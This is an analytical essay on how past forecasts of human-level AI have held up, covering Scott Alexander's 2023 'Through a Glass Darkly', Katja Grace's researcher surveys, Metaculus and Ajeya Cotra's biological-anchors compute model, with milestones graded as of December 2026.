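# Scott Alexander's "Through a Glass Darkly": how past AI forecasts held up

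## What the essay examined and what it concluded

*Through a Glass Darkly* is a 2023 essay by Scott Alexander about how well people have forecast AI progress. Alexander is a psychiatrist in Oakland, California, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The magazine *Asterisk* published the essay that June in its third issue, which was mostly about AI. ChatGPT was about six months old, and the press was calling its rise shocking. Alexander asked whether serious AI forecasters had predicted that rise, and whether their dates for human-level AI deserve any trust. He examined three sets of forecasts and found them all weak, but still advised readers to plan around them.

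### Dates and definitions

Nearly every date in the essay is a median forecast. For one forecaster, that is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2050 may well consider 2035 and 2090 plausible too. For a group, the median is the middle of the members' answers.

A forecast is too late if the event happens before the forecast date, which means the forecaster underestimated progress. It is too early if the date passes without the event, which means the forecaster overestimated progress. Good median forecasts should be too early about as often as they are too late, so a single miss is little evidence of bias, but a long run of misses in the same direction suggests it.

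The forecasts concern transformative AI, by which Alexander means AI that can do everything as well as humans. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs an AI forecasting project, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two prestigious machine-learning conferences, about when something close to this would arrive, and 352 of them answered. In 2022 she put the same questions to a mostly new group of about 740.

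Metaculus is a website whose users forecast thousands of questions. It scores their forecasts as the answers come in, and its combined forecast gives more weight to users who have been right before. Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, instead built a model for her 2020 "biological anchors" report. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and the year when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

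| Source | What it dates | Median around 2020 | Median in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's surveys | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 (asked in 2016) | 2050s |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a fixed set of tests | Late 2030s to early 2040s | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Cotra | Transformative AI, on her own definition | 2052 | 2040 |

The rows describe different events. Grace's definition of what she called high-level machine intelligence requires the machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. Of the two popular Metaculus questions, the easier one required an AI that could pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one required an AI that could give expert-level answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also included a Turing test, in which the AI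 must pass for human in conversation. Metaculus users expected AI that beats humans at everything to arrive one to five years after such systems, so their date for Alexander's event was a little later than the table suggests. Cotra's two dates also use slightly different definitions, because one of her four reasons for moving from 2052 to 2040 was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative.

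### Grading a forecast before the event

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score the forecast dates for it. In 2023, Alexander tested the forecasts indirectly, by asking whether the same forecasters did well on nearer events, whether their answers agreed with one another, and whether their dates stayed stable over time.

The researchers Grace surveyed kept their headline date fairly steady, but they were unreliable on specific tasks and inconsistent when the question was reworded. The 2016 group's answers about specific tasks looked excellent by 2023, but the 2022 group gave future dates for several things AI had already done. When Grace asked the 2016 group about the automation of all occupations, which she regarded as the same question in different words, their median was 2138 instead of 2061.

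Metaculus's headline date was unstable, moving by 15 years within three years, and the site's users often seemed unsure why. Metaculus had a respectable record on nearer-term questions. The forecaster Vasco Grilo had compared it with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event only from how often it has happened before. Metaculus outscored the formula by 1.25 on 1,373 yes-or-no questions and by 0.88 on the 56 of them about AI. Alexander slightly understated the advantage on AI questions when he called it about half as large, since by these figures it was about 70% as large.

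Alexander thought Cotra did best, with a self-consistent model and an estimate that shifted by only 12 years. He gave the small shift little weight because it showed only how far one forecaster had chosen to revise her own estimate. The test of nearer events hardly applied to her, as the essay had no short-range predictions of hers to grade.

Stability seems the weakest of Alexander's tests, because a forecaster who ignored everything that happened between 2020 and 2022 would have passed it perfectly. He wanted it because an explicit model ought to protect its user from each year's news and buzz. That is fair, but a forecaster who changes a date may be reacting to buzz or may have learned something, and the size of the change doesn't show which.

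### Why he kept the forecasts

After that, the obvious conclusion would be "we don't know". Alexander resisted it, on three grounds.

Alexander argued that the forecasts contain some information. Metaculus beats a crude formula, and even in Grace's 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to master tasks had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. The survey evidence is weaker than he acknowledged, because a correlation that small often arises by chance with only 32 tasks. The Metaculus result is stronger, but it concerns questions that close within months or a few years, and skill at those may not extend to forecasts about 2050.

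Alexander next argues that everyone already holds a forecast, a point that does not depend on anyone's track record. If asked whether AI that beats humans at everything is more likely to arrive 20 seconds from now or 20 years from now, most people will pick 20 years. Most will also have a view on 20 years versus 20 millennia. A person who saves for a pension or chooses a degree is acting on such a view, even if they have never put a year to it. The choice is therefore between a forecast that somebody has worked on and one that nobody has examined.

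Alexander's last reason was that he thought people use "we don't know" to justify a definite answer, reasoning that because something isn't definitely soon, it must be far off (or the reverse). He had named this habit earlier that year in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that no one can foresee the results of a technology as radical as AI, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander objected that total ignorance supports a comfortable answer no more than a frightening one. He argued that someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no claim should give it 50 percent, and that anyone who gives a different number is relying on an argument and should state it.

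Of the three, I find the argument that everyone already forecasts the hardest to escape.

Alexander concluded from all this that society should assume transformative AI will arrive 10 to 40 years after 2023, so between 2033 and 2063, with wide room for error on both sides. The ends of this range are roughly where the various medians lie, and he attached no probability to the span between them. Someone who believed Metaculus in 2023 would have put about half their probability on dates before 2033. He left out the 2138 answer, which he conceded was arguably an exception, although it came from the same researchers as the 2061 answer.

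### Whether to correct the dates

Alexander then told his readers not to adjust the range. Some would move the date later because they think bad forecasters fall for hype, and others would move it sooner because they think bad forecasters cling to the status quo, but each group sees only the other's bias. The forecasters had also already thought about these biases. Alexander knew some of the surveyed researchers and Metaculus users personally, and Cotra had discussed at length how she adjusted for hers. A reader who shifts the date on instinct therefore replaces hundreds of people's considered guesses about error with a snap guess.

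This argument works well against corrections that rest on guesses about motive. Alexander still held to it in 2026, when a reader suggested that social pressure had settled Cotra's answer in advance. He replied that one could say the same of anyone making any claim. But a correction based on measured error has evidence behind it. If a bathroom scale has read two kilos light every time someone checked it, adding two kilos is reasonable. So his argument holds only if forecasters' own allowances for bias roughly succeed and their measured errors are not mostly in one direction.

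Cotra's case counts against both. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reported that she had considered possible biases in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given level of AI performance, and had adjusted it towards slower progress. Progress turned out to be much faster than she estimated, and her smaller errors "all shared the same direction". These errors in her inputs are firmer evidence than her headline date, which Alexander judged about twenty years too late by comparison with newer forecasts, since the AI she was forecasting has not yet arrived.

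Some evidence for correcting towards sooner dates was public before the essay appeared. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt described forecasts he had commissioned in 2021 on four AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. Progress on MATH was much faster than the forecasters predicted. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalled that performance had landed in the far tail of their distributions, and that he and the experts he talked to had underestimated it too. This shows a measured error in one direction, but only from one round of forecasts on four benchmarks. The case would be much stronger if forecasts continued to be too late across different subjects and groups of forecasters, after those groups had had time to learn from the first surprise.

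A more theoretical argument supports the same correction. Between 2020 and 2022 all of Alexander's sources moved towards sooner dates, and a forecaster who can see which way the next revision will go has reason to make it now. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argued that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, so nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their credence in something will double. He was writing about the probability of catastrophe, but the same logic applies to forecasts of dates.

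The principle, though, constrains the average revision, not the most likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that present methods keep working and deliver human-level AI in 2035, and a 20 percent chance that they stall and it takes until 2085. The average date is 2045. Learning that the methods work would move that average ten years earlier, and learning that they stall would move it forty years later. Weighted by their probabilities, the two shifts cancel (0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40), so the forecaster is unbiased despite expecting to revise towards an earlier date. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about people whose worry about AI keeps rising. One of its readers added that a steady trend can also come from counting the same evidence twice, in which case the remedy is to reverse part of the change. The principle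 also applies to probabilities and averages, whereas *Through a Glass Darkly* compared medians, which can drift even when the forecaster makes no mistake. A run of revisions in one direction is therefore a reason to look for bias, but does not establish it.

Some of Alexander's readers in 2023 also defended correcting towards later dates. One pointed out that his tallies could catch forecasts that were too late sooner than those that were too early. If researchers predicted 2026 for something that happened in 2022, the forecast immediately counted as too late, but if it was going to happen in 2030, nobody could mark the forecast as too early until 2026 had passed. In the 2022 survey, the soonest median for any task was 2024, so the only errors a check in June 2023 could have found were forecasts that were too late. Another reader thought that the judges had been generous in accepting crude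 tools as successes. Stricter marking would make more of the forecasts look too early.

Predicted dates that pass without the predicted events would support this correction, and there are some recent, mild examples. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared a well-known scenario of very fast progress with what happened in its first year, and found that some measures had fallen behind the scenario while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were mostly close, with one clear underestimate, on a cybersecurity benchmark. Alexander's advice depends on results like Epoch's, where the errors are modest and not all in the same direction.

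Some critics would discard such forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thought Cotra's whole method unsound and has said that it is better to admit ignorance than to offer wrong numbers. But when pressed on whether her dates were too early or too late, he said too late, which lends some support to Alexander's claim that everyone holds a forecast. A reader in 2023 asked how "10 to 40 years, with wide error" differs in practice from "we don't know". Another answered that people tend to hear "we don't know" as "no". That seems right to me, though it concerns audiences more than accuracy. Discarding the forecasts would be justified if they did no better than a fixed rule such as "thirty years from today", or if rewording the question changed the answer more than any evidence did. Grace's surveys come uncomfortably close to meeting the second condition, but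 Metaculus does not, at least on short-range questions.

Alexander has since moved towards earlier dates. In *My AI Opinions* (2026) he gave a 25 percent chance of AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. This is an easier target than doing everything humans can do, so the dates are not directly comparable with his old range, but the new median falls at its early end. He mostly deferred to a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, much as he had recommended in 2023. Where its members disagreed, he sided with the later dates, partly for what he called "cowardly Outside View reasons".

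## Did AI researchers foresee progress or guess a fixed distance ahead?

Grace's surveys are the easiest of Alexander's three sources to check, because she asked researchers to date small, concrete tasks as well as human-level AI. The 2016 survey listed 32 of these milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each researcher saw a random four, so about 44 of the 352 respondents would have dated any one milestone. AI Impacts, Grace's research project, published the exact wording in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year, even if no lab chose to.

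### The case for foresight

In June 2023 Alexander compared the researchers' median forecasts from 2016 with what had happened since. He counted six that were too early and six that were too late, about what an unbiased group should produce. He was most impressed by the forecast for AI that could write a good history essay for a high-school class. The researchers' median date was 2023, the year he judged that AI had managed it.

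A more formal scoring also favoured the researchers. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 90 percent scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Levermore first gave the researchers 0.19, then raised the figure to 0.21 in a revised version after changing his verdict on two milestones.

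In that version Levermore also tested whether moving all the dates would have helped. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times nearer. As of February 2023, neither change would have improved the forecasts.

The researchers did better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Levermore estimated that they expected about nine by then, and he judged that ten had happened. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 31 percent chance, would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. The researchers showed some skill, though not much, at telling easy tasks from hard ones. Four of the eight milestones they had given at least a 50 percent chance by that point had happened, compared with six of the other 24.

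Alexander's six-six split is also less certain than it looks, because his tables disagree about two milestones. In his first table, the six forecasts that were too late concerned building a 3D scene from video, transcribing speech, writing simple Python, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining an AI's moves in a game. But in his table for the 2022 survey, he marked the first two as not yet achieved, which would leave only four that were too late.

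Between five and nine of the forecasts were too early, depending on what one counts. Five milestones were clearly overdue: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, half of the Atari games, and laundry. Translation, with a median date of 2023, was only just due. Three more milestones had happened six months to a year after their median dates.

Alexander also mistook the span between the researchers' 10 percent and 90 percent dates for a 90 percent interval. It is an 80 percent interval, because a tenth of the probability lies on each side. He was impressed that the researchers had missed it only once, on Angry Birds. But only three of the 32 milestones, including Angry Birds, had reached their 90 percent date by June 2023.

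### The 2022 repeat and Platt's law

The 2022 forecasts looked far worse. By June 2023 nine of the milestones had happened, all before their 2022 median dates. This alone is not evidence of bias, because none of the 2022 median dates had arrived yet, so any milestone that had happened was bound to be early. The 2016 tally has a milder version of the same problem, because 21 of its 32 median dates were still in the future.

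Some of the 2022 answers are hard to excuse however they are counted. The program Pluribus beat top poker professionals in 2019, yet the median forecast in 2022 put that milestone in 2027. AI could also group unfamiliar images and write simple sorting code by 2021, but the researchers said 2025 for both. Perhaps they assumed that nothing on the list had been done yet.

To test that, Alexander looked at five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts had put them four to ten years away. The right answer was zero, because the survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, and a lab three months from releasing ChatGPT could do all five.

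Eight of the nine milestones happened before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10 percent chance. In a well-calibrated set of 32 forecasts, about three milestones should happen that early. The eight are not independent, because one product accounts for many of them, but the mistakes about finished tasks came from different parts of the field.

Alexander suspected that the researchers had been choosing time spans that sounded reasonable. He took the idea from Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away, whenever they are made. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that nobody asks which line of research will get there and the forecaster will probably have retired.

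The same habit, applied over shorter distances, could explain why one survey looked good and the next looked bad. Suppose people always predict that AI will be able to do a moderately hard task in six years. People surveyed in 2016 will say 2022, and people surveyed in 2022 will say 2028. If AI can first do the task in 2023, only the 2016 group will look accurate.

Forecasts would have stayed the same between the 2016 and 2022 surveys if researchers had kept to fixed dates, and slipped by six years if they had guessed a fixed distance ahead. The median slip was three years. Most of the slippage was in the nearer dates. The 13 milestones that the 2016 group put less than ten years away slipped by a median of five years, while the 15 that it put exactly ten years away slipped by a median of one. Some of this was sensible. The 2016 median date for laundry folding had passed without a machine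 that met the required standard, so anyone answering in 2022 had to name a later date. The eight-year slip for poker did not have that justification.

The medians also cluster on round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. The five-year tasks included poker, laundry, Lego assembly and the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. Respondents are unlikely to have reached the same number by thinking about each task separately.

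But the researchers' usual answer had halved, which would not have happened if they were always guessing a fixed distance ahead. They had also moved three of the hardest milestones much closer, by 29 years for publishable theorems, 24 for the Putnam and 14 for a best-selling novel. They seem to have noticed progress in some areas while giving stock answers in others.

Platt's law concerns human-level AI, and its record there is mixed. An earlier survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), fits the law fairly well. The experts surveyed gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, some 30 years ahead. Grace's respondents put it 45 years away in 2016 and, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 37 years away in 2022. The distance shrank by eight years over a six-year period, so the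 predicted date barely changed.

### How wording changed the answers

In 2016, the researchers' median forecast was that machines would be able to do every task by 2061, but every occupation only by 2138. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The researchers even expected their own job, AI researcher, to be automated ten years after machines could do every task.

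A second wording effect undermines the history-essay forecast that Alexander admired. Grace asked half the researchers when a milestone would have an even chance of being reached, and their median for the essay was seven years, or 2023. She asked the other half how likely success was within ten, 20 and 50 years, and their medians for the essay were 25, 50 and 90 percent. Their even-odds date was therefore 2036, which was much too late.

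AI Impacts reported that asking for probabilities consistently produced later dates. Levermore thought "consistently" was too strong, because in a sample of ten milestones he found later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two.

Both problems remained in 2023, when Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers. In the raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), people who named a year put even odds on machines doing every task in 20 years, while people who named probabilities reached even odds only at 40 years. Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions into a single distribution with a median of 2073, but he advised against quoting any single year because the researchers disagreed so much. The middle half of them gave full automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1 percent to a 60 percent chance.

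*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about their field. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Their check cannot rule out that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

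Wording effects distort comparisons between years less, provided the questions stay the same. Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The two wordings still produced dates 69 years apart, but both forecasts moved sharply earlier after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This makes the direction of the revision much more credible than either date. It is also evidence against Platt's law, since researchers put machines that could do every task 37 years away in 2022 but 24 years away in 2023.

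AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### The milestones in December 2026

Most of the median dates forecast in 2016 have now passed, so some of the forecasts that Alexander had to leave open can be graded. The table covers eight milestones. For three of them, the forecast date was 2026 and AI had not succeeded by June 2023, so those forecasts could not have been more than about three years too late.

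| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Verdict on the 2016 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | About 40 years too late, if proving them is enough |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | At least 25 years too late |
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2027 | About four years too late, on Levermore's grading |
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | At most about three years too late; too early if still unmet |
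| Assembling any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | At most about three years too late; too early if still unmet |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | At most about three years too late; too early if still unmet |
| Folding laundry | 2021 | 2027 | Too early |
| Beating the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Too early, judged by what labs have done |

The largest errors are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

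This proof alone would not meet the theorem milestone. The original wording required AI to come up with new theorems of publishable difficulty and prove them "routinely and autonomously", but Alexander shortened this to proving them. Alpöge guided much of the work, and the conjecture was 167 years old, so AI did not come up with it.

Other results come closer to the milestone. Todd (2026) noted in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem. That is routine and largely autonomous, though people still chose the questions. On the proving part of the milestone, even the 2022 median forecast was 11 years too late.

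The Putnam verdict is an inference from the same results. By September 2026 AI was scoring 94 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems have known answers, like the Putnam's, but are much harder. A lab that can do this could match the best Putnam entrants within a year if it tried, which is all the survey required. The 2022 median of 2027 was therefore quite good, at most a few years too late, and the researchers deserve credit for moving it so far.

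The researchers did not keep this up. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. That was about 30 years away, the same distance as in Platt's law. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved within two years.

The errors look different outside mathematics and language. Levermore noticed in early 2023 that AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding and behind them in games and robotics. Alexander's tallies fit this pattern. None of the forecasts he judged too late involved playing a game or controlling a robot, and of the five clearly overdue milestones, three were games and one was laundry.

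The evidence on robots is thin, because folding laundry was the only one of the three robot milestones whose median forecast date had passed by then. Alexander also made that milestone sound harder than it was. He described it as folding laundry "as well as the best humans", but the survey's standard was the quality and speed of a median clothing-store employee.

Some of the game forecasts may look too early only because of how they were graded. The researchers predicted when a leading lab *could* beat the best Angry Birds players, but graders can only see whether one has, and labs have little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Forecasts that were too late don't have this problem, since anything AI has done was certainly feasible. So the errors in language and mathematics are better established than those in games.

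It would therefore be a mistake to shift all the researchers' dates by the same amount, or to apply the error on theorems to the 2047 median for human-level AI. That median covers every task, so it depends on the slowest ones to automate, which may well be physical. The researchers' dates for mathematics could be decades too late and 2047 could still be roughly right, unless AI that is good at research also speeds up progress on the slowest tasks.

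## Cotra's computing-power model: a wrong number or a wrong method?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to calculate a date rather than survey people for one, as Grace had. Her median of 2052 now looks far too late. Alexander mostly blames one bad input, but other critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, think the method could never have worked.

### From brains to a date

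The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

Cotra began with the human brain, which she thought performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumed that a transformative AI would need ten times as many, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. A network that used that much computation would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra estimated from existing systems that a network ten times larger needs about six times as many.

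She also had to guess how much experience goes into each example, which she called the horizon length. An AI learning to predict the next word can check its guess within a second, but one learning to master new skills may have to practise for months before it finds out how well it did. The computation needed for training is then:

FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The horizon length was Cotra's biggest uncertainty. She considered anything from a second to several years plausible, and changing it within that range shifts the median requirement from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. So she divided most of her probability among six hypotheses, or anchors, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

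| Anchor | Computation needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | As much as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Enough for a brain-sized network with examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Enough for a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Enough for a brain-sized network with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
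| Long horizon | Enough for a brain-sized network with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much as all animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The other half of the model projects what developers can afford. It calculates effective compute by multiplying spending on the largest training run by the computation a dollar buys and by the gains from algorithmic progress. The chance that somebody can afford to train a transformative AI in a given year is the probability Cotra assigns to the required compute being below that year's effective compute.

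In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, mainly because she changed the target. She had pictured an AI that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to automating the rest. Such an AI could learn mainly from short tasks such as coding, which made the anchors that required less computation more plausible. She also took into account that rising investment could speed up research. Her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 had also been nearly ten times too low, partly because she had used an older chip and ignored the discounts that big companies get. She later gave roughly even odds of reaching a much weaker milestone than transformative AI by 2031 or 2032.

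### The error in algorithmic progress

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander defends almost everything in Cotra's model except the date it predicted. AI improved mainly because developers used more computation, and spending and chip prices followed Cotra's projections fairly closely. But she expected algorithmic progress to make training 1.3 times more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. By Alexander's numbers, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, when she had expected 3.6-fold.

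Alexander puts the distance to transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase. That takes 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year (12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6), but 12 years at 10.7 times a year. If Cotra had got only algorithmic progress right and kept her other estimates, her model would have given 13 years.

Cotra took her figure from Hernandez and Brown, who in 2020 had retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, which dates from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved 1.7 times a year. She knew of only one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress, and it mostly predated modern AI. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model.

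Cotra then slowed the trend to a halving every two to three and a half years. Researchers could work directly on image classification because it is a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody could measure progress towards an AI that didn't exist. She also thought that a transformative AI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her reasons were sensible, but later research found that algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

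On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the error came from Cotra's caution and the rest came from the original study. Without that caution, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. If she had adjusted the study's figure by the same proportion in the other direction, her estimate would have been 2.2 times a year, which was still too slow.

Cotra's case counts against the advice Alexander gave in 2023 not to correct forecasters' dates, because her own adjustment made the forecast worse and some of her other choices also pushed the date later. She saw fairly simple ways for engineers to improve on evolution, but did not lower the evolution anchor to account for them. She also assumed that if even that anchor was too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Her projection of a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was bolder, but a forecaster who repeatedly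 takes the cautious option ends up with a date later than a best guess.

In 2022 Cotra worried that she was revising her forecast too little, because a big change would make her earlier one look unreasonable. She also worried that her friends, most of whom expected AI soon, were influencing her. She knew about these possible biases but not how large they were, and she said she wasn't sure what to do with either concern.

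Even the corrected figure for algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI also reports that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a far higher number by tracking the least computation anyone has needed to match a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to itemise the improvements and suggests smaller gains. It cites 2025 research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that five of the improvements produced a combined saving of less than 1.5-fold.

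If progress were 60-fold a year, Cotra's other inputs would have put transformative AI in about 2025. It did not arrive then, so either that rate does not apply to the most advanced systems or she set the computing requirement much too low. Replacing 1.3 with 3 gives a plausible date, but that is weak evidence that the rest of the model is right.

### How much the other inputs mattered

Alexander's figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared recent data with a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson built at Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson's model still used effective compute, but added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research as it automated more of the work. Davidson estimated that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20 percent of them, and that developers would achieve that increase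 in about three years. By Alexander's account, the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Crox's numbers don't quite match Alexander's. Crox put the growth of effective compute in Davidson's model at about 2.5 times a year, while Alexander put it at 3.6. Crox put the actual growth at about 12 times a year. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of physical computing power, so he may have used the same number twice by mistake. If so, the forecasters underestimated growth by even more than he thought.

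A bigger problem with blaming the forecast's error on one input is that Crox changed more than the growth rates to reach a date of around 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date in Davidson's model only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he estimated that the AI of late 2024 could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That change by itself moved the date to 2032. Crox considered it more debatable than the new growth rates, and Alexander does not mention it.

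Spending mattered too. Growth of 3.6 times a year from 2020 would cover twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. Her date was later partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* showed how much such assumptions matter by putting forecasts from the XPT into Cotra's model. The XPT was a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. About 30 of them answered each relevant question.

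| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent pace, from Crox's growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run doubles | Every 2.5 years from 2025 | Every 8.4 years | Every 9 months |
| Price of computation halves | Every 2.5 years | Every 4.1 years | Every 2.3 years |
| Computation needed halves | Every 2 to 3.5 years | Every 1.6 years | Every 8 months |
| Chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% | |
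| Chance that it is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 | |

The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, which Alexander blames and which may have been her worst input, yet their numbers made the forecast much worse by moving the median date 40 years later. The biggest reason was their estimate of spending. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had already spent more than that by 2023.

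The comparison is rough, because the tournament's questions covered retail chip prices and image classification, which are narrower than Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters also did not endorse her model. With their inputs, it gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave less than 4 percent.

Cotra may still be right that spending growth will slow. Crox also expected a slowdown, because at the recent pace each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres soon after 2030.

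### Whether the method could have worked

In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, Alexander paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that people keep making such estimates, that none has ever worked, and that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another one putting AI 30 years away. This is Platt's law again. Cotra had tried to answer it by showing that her method would also have pointed to about 2050 if used in earlier years. That meets the objection that the method always guesses 30 years ahead, but a fixed date can still be wrong.

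Some readers of Alexander's 2026 review also rejected the averaging. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. Someone who multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But the guesses need some connection to the truth. Cotra's anchors are rival theories, not noisy measurements of the same quantity, so averaging them won't help if they are all wrong. The evolution anchor drew particular scorn because most of the computation it counts took place in nematodes, tiny worms with no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. David Roodman had already criticized a draft in April 2020, mainly for what he called its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*.

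Alexander replies that the strange anchors hardly affect the result because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. Errors in the requirement also matter less when effective compute grows quickly. A tenfold error shifts the date by nearly two years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, but by only one year if it grows 10.7 times. This is a good answer to the complaint about nematodes, but it does not show that the middle anchor is right. Crox's cut of nearly four orders of magnitude moved Davidson's date by eight years.

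David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*, found a weakness in the middle anchor too. Cotra had judged how AI compared with the brain by looking at how other inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this. Cotra's model used a milder penalty than these comparisons suggested, but the objection still applies because the requirement was supposed to describe the AI of 2020.

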